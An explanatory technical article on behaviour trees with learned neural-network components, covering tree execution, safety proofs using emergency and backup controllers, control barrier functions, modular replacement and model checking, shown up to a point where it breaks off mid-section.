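# Behaviour trees with learned components: structure, modularity and safety assurance

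## How a behaviour tree runs and where learned components go

A behaviour tree is a program that chooses, many times a second, which of an agent's skills should run. The agent may be a robot arm, a drone, a video game character or software that defends a computer network. The skills are at the ends of the tree's branches, and the structure above them determines which skill has priority and what the agent tries next when one fails. An engineer can draw the whole program as a diagram and trace its logic.

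Engineers now produce many skills by training neural networks, on examples or by trial and error, instead of writing code by hand. A trained network can steer a drone well, but its weights do not show why the drone turned left, and it is hard to prove that the drone will never fly into a wall. Ögren and Sprague (2022), in *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems*, describe the hope that putting such networks inside a behaviour tree will combine the performance of learning with the guarantees and transparency of the tree. How far this works depends on where the network sits in the tree and which properties of the network the rest of the tree relies on.

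Behaviour trees began in video games, where programmers found that the state machines that controlled their characters had become hard to extend. Damian Isla's 2005 talk on the artificial intelligence of *Halo 2* was a milestone. According to *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020), the idea later reached robotics by two independent routes, one of them a 2012 paper by Petter Ögren on unmanned aircraft. Requirements engineers use an unrelated graphical notation, also called behaviour trees, to specify what a system should do.

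### Ticks, statuses and nodes

A behaviour tree runs when a signal called a tick arrives at its root, the topmost node. Ticks come at a regular rate, and each one travels from the root down some of the branches. A node runs only if the tick reaches it. It then immediately returns a status to its parent: Success if it has achieved its aim, Failure if it cannot, or Running if the work is still under way. *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for checking behaviour trees, assumes that a node waiting on a long calculation returns Running immediately so that it does not block the tree. This matters for a large neural network, which may not produce an output before the next tick.

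The nodes at the ends of the branches are leaves, and each is either a Condition or an Action. A Condition tests something and returns Success or Failure, never Running, and it changes nothing in the world or in the tree. An Action does something, such as moving a gripper, and may return any of the three statuses.

The control nodes sit above the leaves and pass the tick on. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right, stops at the first that returns Failure or Running, and returns that status to its parent. It returns Success only when every child has succeeded. It suits steps that depend on one another, like grasping a cup and then lifting it. A Fallback, which many game programmers call a Selector, also goes from left to right, but stops at the first child that returns Success or Running and fails only when all of them have failed. It suits alternatives, like trying the back door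 when the front door will not open. Two other common types are the Parallel node, which ticks all its children and succeeds when a set number of them do, and the Decorator, which has a single child and alters its status. The textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) describes a Decorator that lets its child run for a fixed number of seconds and then returns Failure, which is a simple way to put a time limit on a learned skill.

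Nodes share a memory called the blackboard. One leaf might write a ball's last known position there, and another might read it. The environment is everything outside the tree, such as wind speed or the position of a person in the room. Formal treatments usually assume that the environment changes only between ticks.

Ögren and Sprague define a behaviour tree as a pair of functions (u, r). Given the state x of the robot and its surroundings, u(x) is the motor command and r(x) is one of the three statuses. A Sequence of tree 1 and tree 2 uses the command and status of tree 2 wherever r₁(x) is Success, and those of tree 1 everywhere else. A Fallback uses those of tree 2 wherever r₁(x) is Failure, and those of tree 1 everywhere else. Either way the result is another pair (u, r), so it can serve as a child in a larger tree. The definition holds whether u is a textbook control formula or a neural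 network.

### A robot whose battery runs low

Take a delivery robot with four leaves. A question mark stands for a Condition and an exclamation mark for an Action.

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── BatteryOK?
│   └── Recharge!
└── Fallback
    ├── AtGoal?
    └── Navigate!    (a neural network)
```

Navigate! turns camera images and the goal's position into wheel speeds. Engineers wrote the other three leaves by hand. Recharge! drives the robot to its dock and sets the blackboard variable *charging* to true, then back to false when the battery is full. BatteryOK? returns Success if the charge is above 20% and *charging* is false. The table shows five ticks from a run of many thousands. A dash means that the tick never reached the leaf.

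| Tick | Charge | *charging* at start of tick | BatteryOK? | Recharge! | AtGoal? | Navigate! | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: setting off | 80% | false | Success | – | Failure | Running | Running |
| 2: mid-journey | 19% | false | Failure | Running | – | – | Running |
| 3: at the dock | 60% | true | Failure | Running | – | – | Running |
| 4: battery full | 100% | true | Failure | Success | Failure | Running | Running |
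| 5: arrival | 62% | false | Success | – | Success | – | Success |

At tick 2 BatteryOK? fails, so the first Fallback ticks Recharge!, which returns Running. The Sequence therefore stops before reaching Navigate!, which loses control of the wheels. This is called pre-emption. It requires no change to the network, which needs neither a battery reading as input nor training on charging. An engineer can change one number in BatteryOK? to raise the threshold to 30%. At tick 4 Recharge! succeeds, so the Sequence ticks the second Fallback and the journey resumes within the same tick.

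The *charging* variable prevents a fault that Colledanchise and Ögren describe in a very similar tree. With only a 20% threshold, the robot would charge to just over 20%, leave, drop back to 20% and return, switching repeatedly between the two tasks. The variable keeps the robot charging until the battery is full.

Their battery tree keeps the robot from running flat only as long as the main task keeps it close enough to the dock to return on the last 20% of its charge. If Navigate! has taken the robot too far away, the tree will still interrupt it at 20%, but the robot will run flat on the way back. The tree can interrupt a learned leaf without any knowledge of the network, but guaranteeing that the interruption comes soon enough requires some. A smaller drawback is that the robot turns back at 19% even when its goal is two metres ahead.

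The table also depends on the Sequence rechecking BatteryOK? at every tick. A memory node instead resumes at the child that was running and skips those that have already finished. Iovino and colleagues describe a use for this in an agent that follows a line of waypoints, where success means being near the point. A plain Sequence would send the agent back to the first waypoint as soon as it set off for the second. But if the root of the battery tree is a memory Sequence, the first Fallback succeeds once, at departure, and the charge can then fall to zero without triggering another check. Colledanchise and Ögren advise using memory only where no unexpected event can undo a finished step, as on a closed production line. Serbinowska and colleagues found a published drone tree in which memory nodes could hide a critical battery level. The naming is also confusing, because what the PyTrees library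 calls a sequence is a "reactive sequence" in BehaviorTree.cpp.

### Where learning can enter

Navigate! is the obvious Action to learn. Pereira and Engel proposed learned Actions in 2015, in work that Ögren and Sprague review. The designer specifies the states, actions and rewards for one leaf, and reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by the rewards) produces the leaf's behaviour. The rest of the tree stays symbolic, including the decision about when the leaf may act. In the delivery robot, the symbolic condition AtGoal?, not the network, determines whether the robot has arrived. If the designer lets the network report its own Success, the test for having finished is no longer symbolic. A whole subtree can also be learned. *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (Sprague and Ögren, 2018) places a learned subtree last in a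 Sequence, after a safety check that can call an emergency controller and a time check that can call a conventional one.

A learned Condition carries a different risk from a learned Action. *Neuro-Symbolic Behavior Trees (NSBTs) and Their Verification* (Serbinowska, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which a small network labels whole numbers as prime or not prime. One leaf stores the label for a position in a list. The next leaf, a Condition, succeeds only if the network gives the number *at* that position the same label. The branching is still symbolic, but the result of the test depends on the network. When a learned Action goes wrong, the Conditions around it can still detect the failure. Suppose instead that BatteryOK? relied on a network that read 40% when the true charge was 10%. Although every node would work as drawn, the tick would never reach Recharge!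 and the robot would stop in a corridor.

Learning can also choose among the children of a control node. A plain Fallback tries its children in a fixed order, but Dey and Child suggested in 2013 that Q-values, which estimate the future reward of an action in a given state, could set the order instead. A simpler version counts how often each child has succeeded. Colledanchise and Ögren give formulas for combining these success rates. A Sequence's success rate is the product of its children's success rates, and a Fallback's is one minus the product of their failure rates. If two children succeed 90% and 60% of the time, a Sequence of them succeeds 54% of the time and a Fallback 96%, as long as the outcomes are independent and the agent tries each child only once. A robot that drops a cup and picks it up again violates the second condition. An agent that always prefers the child with the best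 record may also never learn that another is better.

With a learned order, the list of options and the rule for moving on after a failure stay symbolic. That is enough when the options are interchangeable, like two ways into a building, but not when the tree depends on their order. In the delivery robot's tree, swapping the children of the second Fallback would make Navigate! run before the tree checks whether the robot has arrived, and swapping the two halves of the root Sequence would take away charging's priority over driving. A designer who lets a learning algorithm change the order has to mark which orders it may not change.

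A network can also write a value to the blackboard for other nodes to act on. In the 2025 paper by Serbinowska and colleagues, a network takes the positions of a drone and its target on a grid and writes one of five values: up, down, left, right or no move. The group trained it on routes from A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, for one arrangement of obstacles. The leaf that calls the network always returns Success, so the network affects the branching only indirectly, through a hand-written Condition that reads the stored value at the next tick. If the value is "no move", the drone asks for a new target. The set of values and the consequence of each stay symbolic. An engineer can also add a check between the value and the motors, which is harder when the network drives the motors itself.

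Finally, an algorithm can learn the shape of the tree. Evolutionary methods keep a population of trees, replace a subtree in one (mutation), swap subtrees between two others (crossover), and keep the trees that score best. Any subtree can take the place of another because they all return the same three statuses. Sprague and Ögren mention work that evolved a complete subtree for a Mario game, and other researchers have derived trees from human demonstrations or had language models write them. If the leaves are ordinary code, the running agent is entirely symbolic and contains no neural network, because the learning happened beforehand. The tree can still be hard to read, since evolved trees tend to bloat, growing without getting better. Ögren and Sprague describe two ways to trim them. One is to cut a subtree and see whether the score drops. The other is to calculate the set of states in which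 a subtree can affect behaviour and delete the subtree if that set is empty.

### Neurosymbolic trees, single networks and state machines

"Neurosymbolic" broadly describes systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. The same 2025 paper defines a neuro-symbolic behaviour tree more narrowly, as one in which at least one leaf uses a neural network, either to determine the status it returns or to set a blackboard variable. Navigate!, the prime-number test and the grid drone all fit this definition, but an evolved tree with hand-written leaves does not. A network that reorders a Fallback is also excluded, since a Fallback is not a leaf, but it calls for the same caution.

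The main alternative to a behaviour tree is a monolithic policy, a single trained network that maps observations to actions for the whole task. A monolithic delivery robot would take the battery level as one more input and learn from rewards when to turn back. It might learn to do this better than the tree, continuing when the goal is two metres away and turning back early when the dock is far. But it has no single place where the 20% threshold is set, so an engineer who wants 30% has to retrain and retest it, with no assurance that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged. Ögren and Sprague conceded in 2022 that nobody would need behaviour trees if reinforcement learning could solve every problem from raw sensor readings to actions. They expected modular structures to remain useful "for a number of years", chiefly for safety guarantees and transparency to a human operator.

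The finite-state machine is an older alternative to the behaviour tree. The agent is always in one of several states, and arrows show when it moves to another. Each state needs its own arrows to the states that may follow it, so N states allow roughly N² arrows, and removing one state means revising every arrow that led to it. Colledanchise and Ögren compare an arrow to a Goto statement, which jumps to another part of a program without returning, and a tick to a function call, which returns a result. The two formalisms can produce the same behaviour, since a tree can imitate a state machine just by keeping the current state in a blackboard variable. The dispute is over how easily people can build and change each of them, which only measurements on developers and their code can settle.

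### Four claims to test

Advocates claim that behaviour trees are modular, reactive, readable and checkable. The textbook argues for all four properties mainly from the structure of the tree and from worked examples. A learned leaf makes each claim somewhat harder to support.

Modularity means that engineers can build, test and replace one part without knowing the details of the others. Biggar, Zamani and Shames, whose result Ögren and Sprague summarise, proved a theorem that supports part of the claim that behaviour trees are modular. They measured how tangled a switching structure is by counting the independent loops that remain after each module is collapsed into a single node, and showed that behaviour trees are exactly the structures with the lowest possible score. The theorem covers only how the modules are connected. Two versions of Navigate! can have the same interface but leave the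 robot in very different places when the battery runs low, and Recharge! has to work from wherever the robot is.

The earliest behaviour trees lacked reactivity, the ability to drop a task when something more urgent comes up. They had no Running status, so an agent finished whatever it had started. Iovino and colleagues note the irony that one early critic named the lack of reactivity as the main drawback of behaviour trees. Modern trees react at the next tick, but only to things that some Condition tests. Testing many Conditions at every tick can take a lot of computation, and more still if the Conditions are themselves large networks.

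The argument that behaviour trees are readable rests on the branch above the active leaf, whose node names show why the leaf is running. In an example from Ögren and Sprague, an operator can read from these names that a robot is moving to an object to get near it, grip it and take it to the goal. The operator can see why Navigate! is running, but not why it selected the left-hand corridor. Ögren and Sprague wrote that more work was needed on how people use behaviour trees.

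A behaviour tree is checkable if someone can show, by proof or exhaustive search, that the agent will never do a specified bad thing or will always reach a specified good outcome. This is demanding but familiar when the leaves are hand-written. There are two ways to handle a learned leaf, whose behaviour nobody wrote down. One is to examine the network itself, input by input if necessary. The other is to assume nothing about the leaf except a limit on how far it can move the system in a single step, and then check whether the surrounding nodes can still keep the agent safe.

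## Proofs about trees that contain an unreliable learned leaf

In 2018, Sprague and Ögren proved two theorems about what a behaviour tree can still guarantee when a neural network is in control most of the time. They assume that the engineer knows only a limit on how much the network can change the robot's state between two ticks. Both proofs are short because most of the reasoning is built into the definitions.

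### Trees as regions of a state space

The definitions come from a 2017 journal article by Colledanchise and Ögren, which describes a tree by a function f, a status function r and a time step Δt. The state x is a list of all the relevant numbers, such as position, speed and battery charge. While the tree is in control, f maps the state at one tick, xₖ, to the state at the next, xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ). The function f therefore combines the motor command with the physics of the robot, which the (u, r) definition keeps separate.

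The status function splits the possible states into a success region S, a failure region F and a running region R. When a Sequence or Fallback combines tree 1 and tree 2, it chooses between f₁ and f₂ by the same rule as between their motor commands. Ögren and Sprague derive the regions of the combined tree, where ∩ means "in both" and ∪ means "in at least one":

| | Success region | Failure region | Running region |
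|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | S₁ ∩ S₂ | F₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ F₂) | R₁ ∪ (S₁ ∩ R₂) |
| Fallback | S₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ S₂) | F₁ ∩ F₂ | R₁ ∪ (F₁ ∩ R₂) |

A Sequence therefore succeeds only in states where both children succeed. If lifting the cup always makes the robot lose its grip, the Sequence of grasping and lifting never succeeds.

A tree is *finite-time successful* if it has a deadline τ and a set of starting states R′, its region of attraction, such that every run from R′ reaches S within τ and stays in R′ until then. A tree is *safe* with respect to an obstacle region O and an initialization region I if no run that starts in I ever enters O. The obstacle region can be any set of forbidden states, such as those in which the battery is flat.

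*Safeguarding* is a stronger property that depends on a step length d. A safeguarding tree is safe, reaches its success region S in finite time from anywhere in I, and has an I that contains every state outside S but within distance d of S. A state that starts in S and moves less than d in one tick therefore ends up in S or I. (The printed formula also includes S in I, which cannot be the intention, because I lies inside the running region and S does not.)

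This gives the central lemma, that a Sequence is safe if its first child is a safeguarding tree and its second is any tree that always moves the state by less than d per tick. The second tree has control only while the state is in S. If the state leaves S, it lands in the belt, where the safeguarding tree returns Running at the next tick, takes over and brings the state back to S without entering O. The proof does not depend on the second tree's goal.

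Another lemma shows that the Sequence succeeds within τ₁ + τ₂ if tree 1 succeeds in exactly those states from which tree 2 can finish or has already finished (S₁ = R₂′ ∪ S₂). Roboticists call this idea sequential composition. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) describes it as each controller leading the system into the domain of attraction of another. Colledanchise and Ögren prove in their textbook that behaviour trees generalise it.

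### An emergency controller, a clock and a backup

Sprague and Ögren start from a tree with a conventional, model-based subtree that works but is inefficient. An engineer would like to replace it with a network. They keep both and arrange them like this:

```
Sequence
├── Fallback
│   ├── Safe?
│   └── Emergency!
├── Fallback
│   ├── TimeLeft?
│   └── ModelBased!
└── Learned!    (a neural network)
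```

While Safe? and TimeLeft? both succeed, the tick reaches Learned! and the network controls the system. If Safe? fails, Emergency! runs and the Sequence stops there. Once the time limit expires, TimeLeft? fails at every tick, so ModelBased! controls the system from then on, though Emergency! can still interrupt it.

Both theorems assume that the Safe?/Emergency! pair is safeguarding and that the other two controllers respect its step length. By the central lemma, these two assumptions give safety. The theorems also assume that ModelBased! is finite-time successful, which gives arrival at the goal, and that it has the same success region as Learned!. If the regions differed, ModelBased! could return Success in a state outside Learned!'s success region, and the tick would then pass to the network, which might drive away from the goal. The clock prevents a network that is safe but never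 reaches the goal from keeping control forever.

Theorem 1 adds one condition, S₁ = R′ ∪ S, where S₁ is the region in which the safety pair succeeds, and R′ and S are the region of attraction and the success region of ModelBased!. The tree is then safe and finite-time successful, and it reaches the goal no later than the time limit plus the deadlines of Emergency! and ModelBased!. Because every state in S₁ is in R′ or S, the network can only leave the system in a state from which ModelBased! can finish, or from which Emergency! will first return it to such a state. S₁ also contains all of R′ and S, so ModelBased! never triggers Emergency! on its way to the goal.

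Sprague and Ögren admit that the equation is hard to satisfy and to verify. A designer picks the safety threshold, but the physics determines the region of attraction, so nothing ensures that the two coincide.

The emergency and model-based controllers can undo each other's work if the model-based controller steers the robot into states where Safe? fails. Suppose a robot has to pass a staircase. Safe? succeeds when the robot is at least 1 metre from the edge, but the model-based controller follows a path that comes within 80 centimetres of it. The robot drives along the path until it is slightly closer than 1 metre. Emergency! then backs it off to 1 metre and returns Success, and ModelBased! sends it forward again. This cycle repeats, so the robot avoids falling down the stairs but never reaches its goal.

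Theorem 2 replaces the equation with hysteresis. The safety pair has two success regions, a small one, S₁′, inside a large one, S₁″. It normally uses the large region, but once the state leaves S₁″, Emergency! keeps control until it has brought the state into S₁′. The large region then applies again. The *charging* variable in the battery tree works the same way. The condition relaxes to S₁′ ⊂ R′ ∪ S ⊂ S₁″, where ⊂ means "lies inside". On the staircase, S₁″ could begin 70 centimetres from the edge and S₁′ 2 metres from it, as long as the path from any point in S₁′ stays more than 80 centimetres from the edge.

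The theorem also assumes that the backup leaves S₁″ in finite time from any state inside S₁″ but outside the backup's region of attraction. Without this assumption, the backup could circle indefinitely in that part of S₁″. The proof has two cases once the time limit expires. If the state is in the region of attraction, the backup finishes. If it is elsewhere in S₁″, the backup eventually drives it out, Emergency! brings it to S₁′, and the backup finishes from there. Hysteresis cannot help if the only path to the goal passes closer to the stairs than Emergency! can safely allow.

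### The inverted pendulum

Sprague and Ögren tried the design in simulation on a standard control problem, in which a pole is hinged to a cart on a rail. The pole starts hanging straight down, and the controller has to swing it upright and keep it there by accelerating the cart left and right. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

They used Pontryagin's minimum principle, a classical method in optimal control, to compute a database of efficient swing-ups, and trained a network with three hidden layers of 50 nodes to imitate them. They describe the data as 354,918 pairs of state and control, with 10% held back for testing, although in their figure captions they call these items trajectories. The mean squared error was 0.0021 on the training data and 0.0023 on the test data. ModelBased! is a published control law that brings the system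 to rest upright from any starting state. Emergency! pushes the cart back to the middle of the rail and ignores the pole.

| Controller | Impulse (N·s) | Convergence time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based controller alone | 8.402 | 20.161 |
| Combined tree | 4.479 | 14.785 |
| Network alone | 3.734 | 10.253 |
| Computed optimum | 3.696 | 10.249 |

Impulse is the controller's total effort over the run. The combined tree used 47% less impulse than the model-based controller and 20% more than the network, and its convergence time was about midway between theirs. That is a good result for a design that also comes with a proof, but the table covers only one swing-up task and doesn't show how results vary across starting states. The "optimum" minimised the square of the control signal, which is not quite the quantity in the table.

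The time limit on the network may account for part of the tree's extra time. In one of the runs that Sprague and Ögren plot, the backup takes over at 10 seconds, a quarter of a second before the network alone would have finished according to the table. They do not say which limit produced the 14.785 seconds. If it was also 10 seconds, the tree switched to the backup when the network had almost finished, and a slightly later limit would have removed most of the extra time.

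The learned leaf switches to the model-based formula close to the goal, because the network performs poorly when the pole is nearly upright.

In the proof for this example, S₁′ is the set of states where the cart is within a distance d_safe of the middle, and S₁″ is the set of states where it is nearly at rest in the middle. The claim that S₁′ lies inside S₁″ is therefore backwards. Swapping the names fixes this, and the pseudocode already behaves as Theorem 2 requires, so it looks like a writing error.

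The mismatch in the threshold is more serious. The proof sets d_safe to π²(π + ū), where ū is the strongest push available, because the model-based backup controller may carry the cart that far from the middle. Since π³ is about 31, d_safe exceeds 31 for any ū. In the plotted simulation, however, Emergency! takes over at a distance of 4. The safety guarantee still holds, since a nearer threshold only makes Emergency! take over sooner, but the proof no longer guarantees that the cart arrives. It does not rule out the backup swinging the cart past 4, triggering Emergency!, and having to start again. The bound may be very loose, and the backup may never go that far in practice, but the proof and the simulation use different settings.

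A smaller gap is that the proof bases finite-time success on the model-based controller always converging eventually. A single deadline for all starting states requires a limit on the pole's initial rotation speed, which an engineer could add.

### What the guarantee rests on

A network that produced random commands within the step limit would satisfy both theorems. It would use up its time allowance, and then the backup would complete the task. The proof therefore certifies the system around the network but does not certify how well the network performs. This helps when engineers retrain often, because the certificate stays valid for every new set of weights. The safety argument depends only on the step limit, so it covers even a network that is still learning.

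But the guarantee now depends on the rest of the tree. The Safe? condition has to read the true state, because a wrong reading defeats the guarantee even when every step of the proof is valid. The step limit also has to hold in real time. A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and ticks ten times a second covers 20 centimetres per tick, but if a slow network delays the tree for half a second, it covers a metre. The state also includes nearby people and vehicles, so a belt thick enough for the robot's own movement may be too thin for a cyclist's. Some actions have no useful step length. An agent that can delete a database in one command can go from a safe state to a disastrous one without passing through a belt.

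Emergency! must work from everywhere in the belt. This is easy to prove for a cart on a rail, which only has to brake and reverse. It is much harder to prove for a walking robot halfway up a flight of stairs, because stopping can itself cause a fall.

The requirement for a convergent backup is the most restrictive, because someone must already have solved the task by conventional means. Learning then makes the robot faster or more efficient, but does not let it do anything new. Many engineers turn to neural networks because they have no conventional controller for a task, such as handling soft or unfamiliar objects. They can drop the middle Fallback and keep the safety lemma, but then they have no proof that the robot will finish the task.

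Control engineers used a similar arrangement long before behaviour trees contained neural networks. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a complex controller that performs well but is hard to verify with a simple one that engineers can verify. It switches to the simple controller before the system leaves the states from which it can recover. In the tree, Safe? triggers the switch and Emergency! is the trusted controller that takes over. Sprague and Ögren, who do not cite Sha, split the trusted side into one controller for escaping danger and another for reaching the goal. They also add the clock, without which the switch would never replace a controller that stayed safe but did nothing. The tree format also lets a designer use the whole arrangement as one child of a larger tree. Both designs share the hardest problem, which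 is that the switch needs accurate information about the state in time to act.

### Limiting the network's commands

In their 2022 review, Ögren and Sprague give a convergence theorem that applies to trees of any shape. Each leaf has an operating region, the set of states in which it has control. They number these regions so that a higher number means more progress. If each controller leaves its region within time τ, and only for a higher-numbered region or the goal, the robot reaches the goal within Nτ, where N is the number of regions.

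The specification for a learned leaf is therefore to finish within τ without undoing what earlier leaves achieved. In the example of a robot that fetches objects, most leaves must keep the robot in the safe area with enough battery charge, and the leaf that carries the object to its goal must also keep the object in the gripper.

The review also includes a version for leaves that sometimes fail, taken from Paxton and colleagues. If each controller moves the state forward with probability at least p, the expected number of moves between regions is at most N/pᴺ. With four regions, that is about 6 when p is 0.9 and 64 when p is 0.5. The probability of moving forward must be at least p every time a leaf takes over, so a success rate from tests does not supply p directly. A network that succeeds in 90% of trials may almost always fail from one corner of the room.

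Control barrier functions offer a way to enforce the rule against undoing earlier work. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), an overview of the method, treats safety as invariance, meaning that a system which starts in a safe set never leaves it. The designer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. At each moment the controller may only use commands u for which

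dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Take a robot whose speed the controller sets directly, let h be its distance from a wall in metres, and let α(h) = 0.5h. At 4 metres the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second, at 1 metre it may approach at half a metre per second, and at the wall it may not approach at all. A heavy vehicle needs a different h that takes its speed and braking distance into account, because the set of permitted commands can otherwise be empty just when it matters.

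Özkahraman and Ögren (2020), in *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions*, applied control barrier functions to the structure of a behaviour tree. They consider a Sequence of Fallbacks in order of priority, each of which checks a goal and acts if the goal does not hold. Each condition has its own barrier function. When an action runs, the controller replaces the action's preferred command with the nearest one that keeps all higher-priority conditions true. If no such command exists, the controller drops the lowest-priority conditions until one does. If such a conflict never arises and each action makes steady progress, the robot achieves all N goals within N times the longest time any one goal takes. They call the assumptions of their basic result "quite strong" and say that many of their own examples violate them.

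In one of these examples, a simulated vehicle has to reach a point while avoiding collisions, keeping enough battery and, if possible, staying out of an uncomfortable zone around an obstacle. When the controller always kept it out of this zone, the detour exhausted the battery. When the actions did not account for one another's conditions, the vehicle repeatedly drove into the zone and backed out until its battery was empty, much like the robot at the staircase. With barrier functions, it followed the edge of the zone until the remaining charge no longer covered the detour, then entered the zone and reached the goal.

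They also simulated three underwater vehicles surveying the seabed, one of which started with 30% charge. The vehicles gave up contact with each other when they had to recharge and resumed it afterwards. The priorities also had odd effects. At one point, a vehicle with plenty of charge had to follow two others that had gone to recharge, to stay within communication range.

Neither simulation contained a neural network, but a network could supply the preferred command, since the filter does not depend on where that command comes from. The network would keep control near the boundary, where the filter would adjust its commands slightly instead of overruling them as Sprague and Ögren's design does. However, the engineer needs a model of how the robot responds to every command at every moment, whereas Sprague and Ögren's design needs only a step limit. Each condition also needs a barrier function,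 which is natural for distances and charge levels but much less so for "the cup is in the gripper". Ögren and Sprague write that with safety as the top priority "the robot will always be safe", but this is true only if the model is accurate and at least one safe command exists.

### Replacing a subtree without rechecking the rest

In *On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification*, Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2020) worked out when engineers can swap in a retrained network without repeating all their earlier analysis. They redraw a tree as a graph with one node per leaf. An arrow labelled Success or Failure runs from each leaf to whichever leaf receives the tick after that result. In the battery tree, BatteryOK? has a Success arrow to AtGoal? and a Failure arrow to Recharge!; Recharge! has a Success arrow to AtGoal?; and AtGoal? has a Failure arrow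 to Navigate!.

A module is a group of nodes with a uniform interface. All arrows from outside enter it at the same node. If an arrow leaves the module for a node v, every node in the module has an arrow with the same label, leading either to v or to another node inside. BatteryOK? and Recharge! form a module, because the tick enters at BatteryOK? and any Success that leaves the pair leads to AtGoal?. Recharge! and AtGoal? don't form a module, because BatteryOK? has arrows to both. In a behaviour tree the modules correspond to the subtrees, and an algorithm can find them in time proportional to the square of the number of nodes.

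Biggar and colleagues then prove that replacing a module is no harder to justify than replacing a single leaf, because any condition that makes it safe to swap one leaf has a counterpart for modules, whichever verification method the engineer uses. Engineers can check one such condition locally. A new leaf may replace an old one if it guarantees everything the analysis assumed about the old one and returns Success and Failure in exactly the same states. Anything the engineer could prove about the whole system with the old leaf then remains true with the new one, including requirements that nobody has written down yet.

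Biggar and colleagues demonstrate this on the design of a solar-powered drone that has to photograph a target, land before its battery is empty and avoid flying low in storms. Using an automatic checker, they found that the drone in their initial design would fly up to escape wind without checking its battery, and could run out of power at high altitude. They moved the battery check earlier, but the checker then showed that the drone would land with a low battery and never take off again. After fixing that, they replaced a module of seven nodes and only had to compare the old module with the new one.

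Their drone has an action GoTo, and the analysis assumes that, once airborne, the drone eventually arrives whenever GoTo runs. A conventional autopilot might justify this assumption. If GoTo were a neural network, the local condition would require a proof that the drone also eventually arrives with every retrained version, and such a proof is usually unavailable. A better grasping network can also violate the requirement on statuses. If it reports Success in states where the old one reported Failure, a different leaf runs next, and the condition no longer covers the new network. The improved tree may still be correct, since the condition is sufficient and not necessary, but the engineer has to recheck a larger part of it. Using hand-written Conditions to determine success avoids this problem, because retraining does not change them.

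Shared memory weakens modularity further. Biggar and colleagues assume that a tree chooses its action from the current state alone, in negligible time, and they leave out Parallel and Decorator nodes. A blackboard fits their framework if its variables count as part of the state, but then each leaf's description must list the variables it leaves unchanged. Suppose a new version of Navigate! sets *charging* to false when it starts, perhaps because its developer used the same name for something else. The diagram stays the same, but the robot may now leave its dock with an almost empty battery. Serbinowska and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that blackboards make trees harder to understand and subtrees harder to reuse.

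They also point out that libraries and textbooks define nodes with memory differently. In PyTrees, such a node loses its place when any node above it succeeds or fails, while in the textbook definition it keeps its place until its own Sequence or Fallback has finished. They count at least three definitions of the Parallel node. Moving a subtree from one library to another can therefore change the subtree's behaviour, even if the node names stay the same.

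Subtrees can also interfere through the physical world, even when they share no variables. In Ögren and Sprague's fetching robot, one leaf asks another agent to place the object after the robot's own attempts have failed. Those attempts must remain impossible while this leaf runs. If something makes them possible again, the robot abandons its request, tries once more, fails and goes back to asking.

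An engineer can swap a learned leaf more freely when the rest of the analysis assumes less about it. Sprague and Ögren's safety proof assumes only a step limit. The motors and the tick rate may enforce that limit for any network, in which case a new version needs no new proof. If the analysis instead assumes that Navigate! stays within a set distance of the dock, either a check outside the network has to enforce that distance or someone has to examine the new network.

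## Model checking trees with neural networks inside

A step limit on the network is enough to prove that a tree keeps its agent safe, but showing that a particular network will bring the agent to its goal requires examining the network itself. If a few whole numbers fully describe the network's input, a model checker can do this exhaustively. A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of a system and a property, and searches every state the system can reach for a violation. If it finds one, it prints the run that leads there, known as a counterexample. Otherwise the property is proven for the model, and the remaining doubt is whether the model matches the robot.

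### From a tree to a finite model

The search is certain to end only if the model has finitely many states. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (Serbinowska, Karsai and colleagues, 2024) works out when a behaviour tree meets this condition. It defines a *stateful behaviour tree* as a rooted tree, a set of possible blackboard contents with one as the starting point, a set of possible inputs from the environment, and a transition function. The function takes the currently running node, the statuses so far, the blackboard and the input, and returns the set of possible next situations. Because it returns a set, the model can include events the tree does not control, such as a gust of wind that may or may not push a drone off course. The function f in Sprague and Ögren's proofs, by contrast, returns exactly one next state.

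If the blackboard and the environment each have finitely many possible values, the tree is equivalent to a finite-state machine, and a checker can search it. If the blackboard can hold whole numbers of any size, the tree can imitate any computer program. Serbinowska and colleagues show this by simulating a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer. They store its tape as one very large number and the position on the tape as another, and encode each of its rules as a subtree of three nodes. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it ever stops, so no checker can handle all such trees. Even a small tree can be hard to check. One of their examples has five nodes and, at each tick, halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. Whether the number reaches 1 from every starting value is the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in number theory.

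The group's tool, BehaVerify, therefore works mainly with variables that have a fixed range, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 19. An engineer writes a single text file that describes the variables, the tree, how the environment may change between ticks, and the properties to check. BehaVerify checks the file for errors and translates it into the input language of nuXmv, an existing model checker, which does the search. If nuXmv finds a counterexample, BehaVerify can draw it as one picture of the tree per tick.

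BehaVerify can also use the same file to generate Python code for a robot and monitors that check for violations while the robot runs. This makes the running program less likely to differ from the checked model. Serbinowska and colleagues have run such code on underwater vehicles and quadcopters. The engineer still has to connect the code to the sensors and motors, and nuXmv does not check those connections.

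### "Always eventually" and "always able to"

The 2026 paper on BehaVerify illustrates the properties with a drone that wanders over a 20 by 20 grid:

```
Fallback
├── Sequence
│   ├── AtGoal?
│   └── NewGoal!
└── Move!    (north, south, east or west)
```

When the drone is at its goal, NewGoal! requests another and returns Running. Otherwise Move! picks a direction, and the drone moves one square before the next tick. The model assigns no probabilities to the four directions or to the position of the next goal, and nuXmv checks every possibility.

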